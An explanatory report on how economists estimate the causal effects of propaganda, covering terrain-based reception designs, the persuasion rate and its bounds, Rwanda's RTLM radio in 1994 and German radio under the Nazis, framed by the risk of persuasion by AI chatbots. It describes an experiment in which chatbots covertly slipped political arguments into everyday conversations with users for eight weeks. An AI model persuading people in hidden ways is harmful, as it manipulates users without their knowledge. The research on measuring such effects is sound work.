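# What causal studies of propaganda imply for the risk of AI persuasion

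## How researchers isolate the effect of a broadcast

Propaganda is communication through which a government, party or movement tries to change what a mass audience believes or does. Economists treat it as one kind of persuasion, which *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) defines as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. This definition includes a radio sermon or an argument written by a computer program, but not bribes or force.

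Chatbots now argue well. They hold conversations using language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. In an online survey in August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had some participants chat with a program that argued for giving immigrants without legal status the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others watched a human advocate make the case in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Chatbots may also be cheaper than traditional campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that they cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Yet the same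 paper judged the threat to democracies small for now, because campaigns have no easy way to get large numbers of voters into the conversation. A change in survey opinion is also not the same as a change in behaviour. The best evidence of how mass persuasion affects behaviour comes from older media, above all radio, because election returns and court files recorded what audiences did. This report asks what that evidence implies for persuasion by AI.

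### Why listeners and non-listeners make a poor comparison

People choose which channels they watch. Viewers of Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, vote Republican more often than other people do, but many of them would vote that way if the channel had never existed. Social life can also affect how much people watch. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken 2009), a study of Indonesian villages, gives the example of an incompetent village head who organises few social activities, so villagers have less to do and watch more television. A researcher who compared viewing hours with club membership would wrongly conclude that television had reduced membership.

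Broadcasters also choose where to transmit. The founders of the Rwandan radio station that called for the killing of the Tutsi minority in 1994 put their main transmitter on a mountain in their movement's political heartland. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) points out in *Propaganda and Conflict* that simply comparing places with good and bad reception would probably understate the station's effect, since fewer Tutsi lived where the signal was strongest. The same comparison overstates the effect of Fox News, so researchers can't correct for these errors with a rule of thumb.

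In the 1940s and 1950s, sociologists followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most became more convinced of the views they already held. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, political scientists and psychologists agreed for decades afterwards that political communication had "minimal effects". That may have been true of those voters, but following them through a campaign could not show what they would have thought without one.

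Researchers can isolate the effect of a message by choosing at random who receives it, because any other differences between the two groups are then due to luck. In 2005 Gerber, Karlan and Bergan ran a field experiment, meaning a randomised study in people's ordinary lives, by giving out free newspaper subscriptions in northern Virginia before an election for governor. Such an experiment is impossible for the propaganda of the 1930s and would be unethical for incitement to murder, so economists look for accidents that exposed some people to a broadcast and not others, as if at random.

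### The reception design

Studies of radio and television often rely on hills that happen to block a signal. If two villages are equally far from a transmitter but a ridge stands in front of one, only the other gets a clear signal. Olken used an early version of this design, and Yanagizawa-Drott credits that study as the first to identify media effects this way. The design has since become standard.

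1. **Transmitter data.** Researchers collect the location of every transmitter, the height of its antenna, its power and its frequency, usually from government or engineering records. The records have gaps. Where heights or powers were missing in Indonesia, Olken filled in values from similar stations in similar areas.

2. **A terrain model.** In empty space a signal weakens with the square of the distance. On real ground, hills block it, and although some of it bends around a ridge, what arrives on the far side is weaker, the more so at high frequencies. Broadcast engineers predict the result with software called the Irregular Terrain Model, which combines the transmitter data with a digital map of elevations. Olken calculated the signal in each subdistrict from every transmitter of each television station and kept the strongest. The predictions held up: for all 11 national channels, the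 share of village heads who reported that they could receive the channel climbed with predicted strength along nearly the same S-shaped curve.

3. **Controls for distance and altitude.** Somebody decided where to put the transmitter, so closeness to it is no accident. Olken ran the model a second time as if the ground were flat and empty, and held this "free-space" signal constant in the statistical analysis. High villages get better reception and may also live differently from villages in the plain, so altitude needs the same treatment. The variation that survives comes mainly from the shape of the land between the mast and the village.

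4. **Comparison of neighbours.** Olken compared villages only with others in the same district, an area of some 33 kilometres by 33 in Java, so that broad regional differences in wealth or custom could not drive the result. This is expensive in information. It threw away three quarters of the variance in the number of channels that the Javanese survey recorded.

5. **Balance checks.** If reception works like a lottery, villages with good and bad signals should otherwise look alike. Olken tested 24 characteristics, among them population, schools, mosques and the clubs that existed before private television arrived. Three were related to reception. After the removal of two extreme subdistricts out of 155, none of the three was. A check of this kind covers only what somebody wrote down, and a difference that no census recorded would escape it.

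6. **Placebo tests.** A hill that blocks propaganda also blocks music and weather reports, so a researcher looks for an effect where the theory predicts none. In Rwanda, coverage by a second station, which did not broadcast the calls to genocide, had no effect on violence. Had it had one, radio in general, or life in well-connected villages, would have become the likelier explanation.

Olken studied social life, not propaganda. Each additional television channel was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of watching and listening, a rise of 8 percent, and with 7 percent fewer social groups in the village. The Javanese survey was too small for an analysis using only the variation from the terrain model, so Olken applied the model to national data from before and after private television began spreading across Indonesia in 1993. Participation in social organisations fell in those data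 too.

### What the terrain cannot reveal

A map of signal strength does not show who listened. No survey of listening exists for the Rwandan station, and only about a third of households in the areas studied owned a radio, although people without one could listen at a neighbour's. Hills also affect radio and television signals together. Half of the additional 14 minutes in Java therefore went to radio, and Olken did not try to determine which of the two reduced participation in clubs.

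A more serious limit is that this design misses effects shared by the whole country. If a broadcast emboldens an army command, or every newspaper reprints it, villages on both sides of the ridge change together, and researchers can't detect the change by comparing them. The estimate therefore measures only the additional effect of living within reach of the signal. It may leave out most of what the station did, or a national reaction against the station, and researchers can't tell which from the data.

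People who hear a broadcast can also pass its message on to a village where a hill blocks the signal. Economists call effects on people who did not hear the broadcast themselves spillovers. They bias the comparison because the village without reception no longer shows what would have happened without the broadcast. If its inhabitants copy their neighbours, the gap between the two villages is smaller than the station's real influence. A researcher can partly correct for this by measuring how much of the surrounding area also had reception, as Yanagizawa-Drott does.

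### Being offered a message and receiving it

Researchers can observe who could receive a broadcast but seldom who listened, so most of these studies estimate an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone who could have received the message, including those who never heard it. The effect on people who did hear it is normally larger. Researchers estimate it by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the difference in listening rates between the groups with good and poor reception. This estimate applies to people who listened only because the signal was good. It may not hold for devoted fans who would have found a way to listen anyway.

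The distinction matters just as much for chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, they had one group's chatbot slip in arguments against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. The subject came up in conversation for only 60 percent of that group. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). Dividing by 0.6 gives an effect of roughly 0.057 on the people who were exposed, assuming the instruction changed nothing for the rest. One openly persuasive conversation, which a separate group had at the end of the study, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Missing exposure therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and the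 rest is probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

### The persuasion rate

Studies differ in how many people a message reached and in how many already agreed with it, which makes their raw effects hard to compare. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put them on a common scale with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna had earlier devised with Ethan Kaplan for a study of Fox News. It estimates the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and would not have acted that way anyway:

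f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here T stands for the treatment group, such as towns with good reception, and C for the control group, such as towns without it. The two y terms are the shares of each group that take the action, and the two e terms are the shares that receive the message. The last term, y0, is the share that would take the action without any message, so 1 − y0 is the share still open to persuasion.

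Suppose a party's station reaches 60 percent of people in towns with a clear signal and 20 percent in towns behind hills. The party wins 33 percent of the vote in the first set of towns and 30 percent in the second. Dividing the 3-point difference in votes by the 40-point difference in exposure gives 0.075. At that rate, the 20 percent who listen behind the hills account for 1.5 points of the party's vote there, so without the station it would have won 28.5 percent, which is y0. That leaves 71.5 percent of people to persuade, and dividing 0.075 by 0.715 gives a persuasion rate of about 10.5 percent. Researchers who cannot work out y0 often use yC instead, which is 30 percent here and would give a rate of 10.7 percent.

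A small effect can thus correspond to a high persuasion rate. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one point, but its persuasion rate is 50 percent because only one voter in ten received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway. In real studies, free copies of *The Washington Post* moved the vote in Virginia by 11.2 points, while the arrival of Fox News on local cable moved the vote in those areas by 0.4 points. The persuasion rates were closer, at about 20 and 11.6 percent, because Fox News had reached far fewer additional people.

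In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's 2010 review, persuasion rates ranged from about 1 to 20 percent for messages to voters, 0.7 to 7 percent for advertising to consumers and 4 to 30 percent for appeals to donors. The rate was 0.01 percent in a single study of investors. The main estimates for partisan media's effect on vote choice were between 6 and 20 percent. Some of these figures are minimums, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow assumed that everyone had received the message when they had no data on exposure.

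Others are probably too high. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the usual formula does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population. Its first part describes people whose exposure depended on the accident, while 1 − y0 describes everybody. The two fit together only if the message works equally well on all. When Jun and Lee applied the formula to the Virginia experiment, counting regular newspaper reading as exposure, it returned 110 percent, which is impossible for a share. They recommend reporting a range, whose lower end is (yT − yC)/(1 − yC). For the invented station that is 3 divided by 70, or 4.3 percent, and the upper end of their range would be 70 percent. The single figure of 10.5 rests on an assumption about people that the data cannot confirm. For several studies of election turnout, the correction is large:

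| Message | Turnout with and without it (%) | Additional exposure (points) | Rate in the 2010 review (%) | Lower bound for the whole population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | 47.2 and 44.8 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| Phone calls by Youth Vote, four cities, 2000 | 71.1 and 66.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 15.0 |
| Phone calls to people aged 18–30, two cities, 2000 | 41.6 and 40.5 | 41.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
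| Local newspapers, US counties, 1869–1928 | 70.0 and 69.0 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 3.2 |

Even these bounds assume that the message drives nobody away. If it does drive some listeners away, an effect known as backlash, the formula gives only the difference between those persuaded and those driven away. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) extends the measure to studies that compare people just on either side of a cut-off.

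DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the persuasion rate varies with the quality of the message, the motives of the sender and what receivers already believe. Newspaper endorsements of Al Gore in the 2000 presidential election illustrate the last two. *The Denver Post*'s unexpected endorsement had a persuasion rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for *The New York Times*'s expected one. A rate measured in one country's radio audience is therefore weak evidence about another audience, and even weaker evidence about a different technology.

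### Opinions, votes and violence

The outcome a study measures also matters. Survey experiments on chatbots mostly record attitudes, often minutes after the conversation, as Chen and colleagues did. Changing an answer on a five-point scale has no consequences for the participant, and the change may not last. In a field experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a campaign for governor of Texas randomized where its television advertisements ran first. The advertisements strongly affected voters' opinions of the candidates, but the effects soon faded. Votes can also change without a detectable change in attitudes. The Virginia subscriptions had no significant effect on political attitudes or knowledge, but more of the people who received the *Post* reported voting for the Democrat.

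The persuasion rate suits voting because a vote is a yes-or-no act, and official returns record votes town by town. Voting is also secret and takes little effort, and a voter who was nearly undecided needs only a slight push. Taking part in violence is much harder, because participants risk injury and have to overcome an aversion to harming neighbours. Their risk depends on how many others join in and whether the state will punish them. A broadcast can change whether people take part without changing anyone's opinion of the victims, for example by making it known that the authorities want the killing done. A persuasion rate for votes therefore gives little guidance about how broadcasts affect killing. Violence is also measured less accurately. The Rwandan data count people whom local courts later prosecuted, and in some villages that was more people than had committed the crimes, while in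 others it was fewer.

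## Rwanda in 1994 and the station that called for killing

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide to one radio station, and some researchers doubt that the effect was even that large. Yet people often cite Rwanda as proof that broadcasts can make a population kill. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers there, later compared Rwandan radio to the voice of God, which suggests a much larger effect than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, lists many claims of this kind and argues that they go far beyond the evidence.

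### RTLM and the government

About nine in ten Rwandans were Hutu and one in ten Tutsi. Tutsi had once formed the ruling elite, but after independence in 1962 Rwanda became a one-party state under Hutu control, and waves of violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invaded from Uganda. The government signed a peace agreement with the rebels in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane of the president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists seized the government, and soldiers, militias and civilians began killing Tutsi across the country. By the time the rebels won the war in July, at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead, along with many Hutu who had opposed the killing.

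Extremist Hutu politicians founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) as a private company, and it went on air in July 1993. The government station, Radio Rwanda, played old standards, and many listeners distrusted its news. RTLM offered talk shows and Congolese hits and soon became the most popular station in the country. It was private mostly in name, since President Habyarimana backed it and one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had earlier run the state agency that regulated the media. Nahimana wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read. On the morning after Habyarimana's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported the news. Once the extremists held power, RTLM in effect spoke for the government, and the new prime minister appeared on it.

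RTLM's presenters reported rebel atrocities, accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels and called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. They presented killing Tutsi as self-defence. After the coup, they also told listeners that the new government would not protect Tutsi or punish people who killed them or took their property. They said the government wanted Hutu to take part and that anybody who refused was an accomplice of the enemy. Listeners had reason to believe this, because militias and the army were killing thousands of Hutu who opposed the new government.

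In 2003 a United Nations tribunal convicted Nahimana and two other men of genocide and of inciting it. According to the International Justice Resource Center, appeal judges overturned several of these convictions in 2007 but upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement through RTLM. Incitement to genocide is a crime whether or not anyone acts on it, so the verdict does not establish how many people acted on the broadcasts.

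### Neighbouring villages with and without a signal

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that number with the reception design, which relies on hills blocking the signal in some places by chance. He reports that RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. He predicted whether an ordinary receiver could pick up the station in each 90-by-90-metre square, then calculated the share of each village's area that had reception. His "villages" are administrative sectors with an average of 4,850 inhabitants. He had usable data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 sectors. The others were missing mainly because many of their names did not match across records.

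To measure participation, he counted people prosecuted in the *gacaca* courts, local courts the government set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. About 77,000 people faced charges for what he calls militia violence, as organisers, leaders or members of militias and other armed groups. Another 432,000 faced charges for what he calls individual violence, meaning attacks by people who belonged to no such group. The average village in the data had 59 militia cases and 330 individual cases.

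He compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative level up, and controlled for altitude and distance from the transmitter. With these controls, reception was not significantly related to population, slope direction, or distance from roads, towns and the border.

The model treats the logarithm of prosecutions as β times coverage, plus the controls. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates of β for all violence ranged from 0.484 to 0.526, depending on the controls. Since e^0.484 is about 1.62 and e^0.526 is about 1.69, a village with full coverage had 62 to 69 percent more prosecutions than one with no coverage.

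But hardly any villages had full coverage. Using the same data, Danning (2018) reports in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that the signal reached a tenth of the median village, and that only 104 villages had reception over at least half their area. A more realistic comparison is between villages one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points, apart in coverage. The village with more coverage had 12 to 13 percent more prosecutions overall, 13 to 14 percent more for militia violence and 10 to 11 percent more for individual violence. The difference between the increases for militia and individual violence is too small to distinguish from chance. All these figures are imprecise. With the fullest set of controls, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of full coverage runs from about 2 to about 157 percent.

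### Militias in the next village

The broadcasts also affected villages that could not hear them. Militia violence in a village was higher when more people within 10 kilometres had reception. One standard deviation more coverage among these neighbours raised militia prosecutions by about 48 percent, compared with 13 to 14 percent for a village's own coverage. The larger figure is plausible because nearly 97,000 people lived within 10 kilometres of the average village, 20 times its own population. Each nearby listener had about a fifth of the effect of a listener in the village itself. Yanagizawa-Drott found no effect beyond 10 kilometres, and no significant spillover for individual violence at any distance.

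He then used these estimates to calculate how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received the station:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share (%) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, direct effect only | 77,269 | 5,958 | 7.7 | 2,098 |
| Militia, direct effect and spillovers | 77,269 | 22,428 | 29.0 | 6,204 |
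| Individual | 432,557 | 28,317 | 6.5 | 15,179 |
| Total | 509,826 | 50,715 | 9.9 | 21,358 |

The station accounts for about 6,000 militia members through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception nearby, together more than a quarter of all militia cases. In total, it accounts for about 51,000 participants. That is only 10 percent of those prosecuted because most of the country had little or no signal. Given the estimate's standard deviation, the data are consistent with any total from roughly 9,000 to 93,000.

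These are estimates of participants. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 of them, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls this assumption speculative because there is no reliable count of deaths by village. The calculation also depends on the assumption that no other propagandist would have taken RTLM's place.

Since so much of the total depends on spillovers, it matters whether they are real. The terrain model makes mistakes, and a village whose neighbours have a good signal may well have a better one than the model predicts. Coverage nearby would then partly stand in for coverage at home and produce a spillover that did not exist. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how large this false spillover could be. Let δ be the true effect of a village's own coverage, h the share of the variance in predicted coverage that reflects real differences, and π the error in nearby coverage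 as a proportion of the real variance. With no true spillovers, the coefficient on nearby coverage would be:

δ(1 − h)/(1 − h(1 − π))

Engineers ran the same terrain model in different software and compared its predictions with actual reception. Their results suggest that h is about 0.8. Combined with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, this implies a δ of 0.62 and a π of 0.72, and the formula gives a false coefficient of 0.16. Even if h were only 0.4, the false coefficient would be 0.42. Yanagizawa-Drott found a coefficient of 2.04, with a lower confidence limit of 0.53, so errors in the map are unlikely to explain the spillovers.

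### A possible threshold

Militia violence barely changed as coverage rose from low levels, then increased sharply once a large share of a village had reception. This threshold could arise because people's actions encourage others to act, which makes a message's total effect larger than its direct effect. The ratio of the total effect to the direct effect is called the social multiplier.

In a 2009 draft, Yanagizawa-Drott modeled how the broadcasts might have led people to join attacks. In the model, each person is unsure whether joining will benefit them. Because a broadcast is public, listeners know that others have heard it too. If joining is worthwhile only when many others join, the broadcast gives each listener a reason to expect that others will, and this reason becomes stronger as more of the village listens. If people preferred to leave the killing to others, each increase in coverage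 would have less effect than the last.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the evidence that coverage had any effect. Few villages had high coverage, so the estimates for them have wide confidence intervals. Individual violence showed no similar jump. Yanagizawa-Drott describes the pattern only as consistent with a multiplier, and notes that it could also arise if hearing the same thing from several neighbours made people more likely to believe it.

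### Was it the content?

Yanagizawa-Drott used Radio Rwanda for the placebo test. The station had broadcast some propaganda against Tutsi before the genocide, but it was much less extreme than RTLM's, and internal power struggles kept the station largely inactive in the opening weeks. In an analysis of both stations together, the coefficient was 0.560 for RTLM and almost exactly zero for Radio Rwanda. But the standard error for Radio Rwanda was 0.275, so an effect nearly as large as RTLM's remains possible. The test makes it more likely that the content of the broadcasts mattered, but cannot prove it.

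The test also addresses a possible bias in the court records. After the genocide, Radio Rwanda belonged to the new Tutsi-led government and could have encouraged witnesses to come forward, which would have raised prosecutions wherever people could hear it. The data show no such increase. Another possible bias would make the estimate smaller than the true effect, because fewer survivors would remain to testify in villages where RTLM caused more deaths.

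Yanagizawa-Drott also checked his result without court records, using a household survey from 1999 and 2000 in which women in about 2,400 households across 332 villages reported how many of their children had died. More children had died in villages with better RTLM reception. This link appeared only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly for sons, which fits the fact that the killers targeted males most. The survey includes deaths from every cause and misses families in which nobody survived, but these biases would not obviously produce a link with the reception of one station. A link confined to families who were present in 1994 is also hard to explain by anything other than the genocide.

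### Schooling, minority size and the hatred nobody measured

Effects were larger where fewer Hutu had been to school. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the effect of full coverage was about half as large. Results for literacy were similar, and in the 2009 draft the broadcasts had no effect in the most literate third of villages. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes this to literate people's access to other news, since Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers. Schooling might instead have made listeners more receptive, because Rwandan schools taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes.

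The effect was also larger where Tutsi made up a smaller share of the population, but only for individual violence, perhaps because civilians thought it riskier to attack a larger group. Both findings are suggestive at best. The data on education and ethnicity exist only for whole communes, and some of the estimates lose statistical significance when he separates the two types of violence. Communes with more schooling also differed in other ways, which he could only partly control for, using the share of houses with cement floors as a measure of wealth.

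There are no data on how much the people of each village hated or feared Tutsi before RTLM went on air, so the study cannot show whether the broadcasts created these feelings in people who lacked them or led people who already had them to act. Yanagizawa-Drott writes that existing animosity and the history of civil war probably mattered just as much as the factors he examined.

### Changed calculations and recruitment

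Yanagizawa-Drott describes two ways the broadcasts could have produced these effects. First, they could have changed what listeners expected to gain or lose by taking part. People learned that they could kill and loot without punishment and that refusing was dangerous. Killers interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld talked about the cattle and sheet metal they brought home, and one said killing was more productive than growing crops. Second, the insults may also have made people want to take part. We cannot tell the two effects apart from the data.

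RTLM could also have influenced people who never heard it, by persuading a few militia leaders who then recruited them. The interviews support this account. Straus's respondents described a core of local leaders and violent young men who went from house to house and through markets and bars, recruiting others for the manhunts. Hatzfeld's respondents described militia members who came from neighbouring hills to lead the larger attacks, and whose enthusiasm put pressure on everyone else.

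*Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2015) offers independent support without using radio data. It used the fact that rain on dirt tracks made it harder for armed groups to travel from the main road to a village. Areas with heavy rain during the genocide had fewer militiamen and, as a result, fewer civilian killers, according to AEA's summary of the published version, *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021). Rogall estimated that some 50,000 soldiers and militiamen, about a tenth of all perpetrators, were ultimately responsible for more than 80 percent of Tutsi deaths.

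This is in some tension with one of Yanagizawa-Drott's results. If radio increased militia activity in neighbouring villages, and militias recruited civilians wherever they went, individual violence should have risen there too. He found no significant increase, and suggests information may have travelled more easily within militia networks. His estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate spillover, so the two studies may not conflict.

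### Straus on reach, timing and the killers' accounts

Straus first argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that the genocide took place nationwide, while RTLM's signal covered only part of the country. Yanagizawa-Drott agrees that coverage was limited, and his map shows the signal reaching less than a fifth of the average village. This limited reach counts against the belief that radio caused the genocide, but not against an estimate that it caused 10 percent of the violence. The two researchers disagree about how powerful the transmitters were. Straus cites a Rwandan technician who told the tribunal that the one in Kigali had 100 watts and the one on Mount Muhe was less powerful. Yanagizawa-Drott uses a figure of 1,000 watts for Mount Muhe, which he got from the Rwandan broadcasting agency. If the technician was right, the coverage map greatly exaggerates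 reception in the north-west.

Straus also compared four guesses at the station's range with the dates when killing began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none matched well. Under the guess closest to the technician's testimony, killing began early in most areas with a signal, but also in many areas without one. Most of the murders took place before 7 May, whereas most of the openly inflammatory broadcasts on record date from 13 May or later. The tribunal's judgement lists only about ten cases in which an attack followed the naming of a person or place on air, most of them around Kigali.

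The broadcasts on record are a small sample. Of the 34 transcripts that Straus analysed, only four come from the first month of the genocide, and 11 have no date. Straus acknowledges the gaps in the record. He also left out any effect of the nine months of broadcasting before the genocide. He looked for explicit terms such as "exterminate" and "inyenzi", but Chambers and Wahutu (2024) argue that RTLM's messages camouflaged the genocide. If so, a count of explicit terms would miss some of the incitement.

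His strongest evidence comes from 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, sampled at random in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85 percent of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their most important reason. Most said that somebody had recruited them face to face. Their denials are more believable because blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, though convicts may lie.

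These answers are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. A man recruited by a neighbour would truthfully say that radio had not led him to kill, even if a broadcast had prompted the neighbour to act. The 15 percent who said radio had led them to take part were also more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. This would be expected if RTLM worked mainly through a small number of organisers, but also if the most violent men had sought out the station because they already agreed with it, and Straus says he cannot tell which came first.

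Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that a causal estimate does not refute Straus's main claim that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Every village in the data went through the same civil war and coup, so the estimate cannot show what RTLM would have done in a country at peace. Straus kept his position after Yanagizawa-Drott's paper appeared. A 2019 reprint of his article *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* still describes the effects as "conditional and marginal" and concludes that radio emboldened hard-liners and reinforced in-person recruitment.

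### Danning on reception and listening

Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, doubts that coverage is a good measure of listening. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened in groups at bars and markets. Rwandans also listened in groups, and they farmed mostly on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Two villages in one commune had coverage of 5 and 13 percent, but if men from both spent their days on high ground, they may have heard about the same amount. Danning repeats a story from *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) about a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told a crowd what he had heard.

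If people with poor reception found ways to listen, villages with and without coverage differed less in what they heard than the map indicates, which would make the estimated effect too small. Such errors would not create an effect where none existed unless they were related to violence. A government programme had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and Danning suggests that if their choice depended on the terrain, the map could be systematically wrong. He does not show that this happened, or which way it would bias the result.

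He also tested whether coverage helps predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest. For a random pair of villages, the model correctly picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time with the coverage variable and 64.5 percent without it. The difference was nearly as small when he examined militia and individual violence separately.

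Such a test could easily miss a real effect of this size, so its result is weak evidence for Danning's conclusion that something is wrong with the coverage variable. A difference of one standard deviation in coverage changes prosecutions by about 12 percent, while the standard deviation of prosecutions between villages is 85 percent of the average. A village's commune also accounts for 72 percent of the variation in coverage, so leaving coverage out removes little information useful for the prediction. The test does show that RTLM explains very little of the variation in violence between villages.

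Danning accepts that RTLM's broadcasts told killers where to find particular victims. But in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, an article for his employer, FIRE, he disputes the belief that hate speech leads ordinary people to hate and kill when they otherwise would not. Yanagizawa-Drott's data cannot confirm that belief because they contain no measure of hatred.

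### Starting the killing or adding killers

*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) presents a more direct challenge. It uses new data on RTLM's coverage and measures of participation that it describes as more accurate than those in earlier studies. Killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but the paper found no significant relation between coverage and the level of participation in many versions of the analysis. It suggests that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the genocide locally.

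Their result on timing weakens Straus's argument that the places where killing began first did not match RTLM's range, which he had to guess. Their result on participation contradicts Yanagizawa-Drott's central estimate but may be compatible with a smaller effect. The confidence interval around his estimate starts just above zero, and failing to detect a modest effect does not show that there was none.

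Straus's account of the genocide's spread suggests how radio coverage could have affected when the killing began but not how many people took part. Where the dead president's party was strong, hard-liners began killing at once. Elsewhere moderates resisted, in some places for two weeks or more. But the hard-liners eventually won in every area that the rebels had not yet taken, and they recruited large numbers of men. If RTLM helped them win sooner, killing would have started earlier in areas with a signal, but not necessarily with more killers. The earlier start could still have led to many more deaths, because Tutsi in those areas would have had less time to escape.

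There is therefore better evidence that the station influenced organisers and the first days of killing than there is for the figure of 51,000 participants, which depends on one coverage map and one set of court records. The evidence is weakest that it converted ordinary listeners on a mass scale. Much of what RTLM told people was also persuasive only because of who backed it. A station without ties to the army and the militias could have used the same insults, but it could not credibly have promised impunity or threatened those who refused.

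During the genocide, Dallaire asked other countries to jam the station's signal. The US Department of Defense put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwandan sovereignty and freedom of speech. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate implies that jamming could have kept tens of thousands of people from taking part. If Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues are right, jamming would mainly have delayed the killing in some areas, and only if it had begun before the president's death or within days of it.

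## German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it, 1929–1939

RTLM supported the same cause throughout its existence, so Yanagizawa-Drott could only compare villages with and without reception. In Germany, researchers can also compare radio's effects before and after early 1933, when the Nazis took over a network that had been broadcasting against them. The message reversed, but the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses this reversal to estimate how radio affected votes, party enrolment and the persecution of Jews.

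### Who was allowed to speak

Regional broadcasting companies began operating in Germany in 1923 and 1924. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations carried no campaigning before the 1928 election. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's reparations under the Treaty of Versailles. The government used radio to oppose it, and from then on the stations carried more and more political news and speeches that favoured the government.

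In the 1930 campaign, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the 1932 presidential election, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could use the radio. Nazi politicians spoke on air three times before the July 1932 election, while the chancellor was courting their party, and not at all before the November election. Adena and colleagues counted four Nazi radio appearances in the ten years before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. They counted 28 in the five weeks between his appointment and the 5 March election, 16 of them by Hitler.

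These counts show which side the broadcasts favoured but not how strongly. The study therefore codes the content as 0 in 1928, −1 from 1929 to 1932 and +1 from 1933.

Radio reached many Germans, but far from all of them. Subscriptions rose from almost none in 1924 to nearly 5 million by the end of 1933, in a country of 65 million people. A third of households owned a set in 1934, and 65 percent did by 1938, after the Nazis had organised the mass production of a cheap receiver.

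### Measuring access in a flat country

Adena and colleagues used the Irregular Terrain Model to predict radio signal strength at each election in 958 districts, and in 1,391 cities for the data on antisemitic acts. They converted signal strength into a predicted subscription rate using the share of households in each district that had a radio subscription in April of 1931, 1932 and 1933. A signal one standard deviation stronger went with a subscription rate 2.8 percentage points higher in 1930, when the average rate was about 19 percent.

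Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so the study also uses variation from distance to the transmitters, which Olken and Yanagizawa-Drott held constant in their studies. Relying on distance is a weakness because the transmitters stood in or beside big cities, and city people differed from villagers in many ways that affect voting. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion, unemployment and votes cast in 1924, and compared districts only within the same region. Even among otherwise similar places, signal strength was related to property taxes and the share of white-collar workers.

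Changes over time make up for much of this. Engineers added and upgraded transmitters between 1930 and 1932, so a district with a poor signal at one election could have a good one at the next, and researchers can compare the district with itself. The reversal of content helps even more, because a hidden difference between districts with good and bad reception could explain the results only if it hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933.

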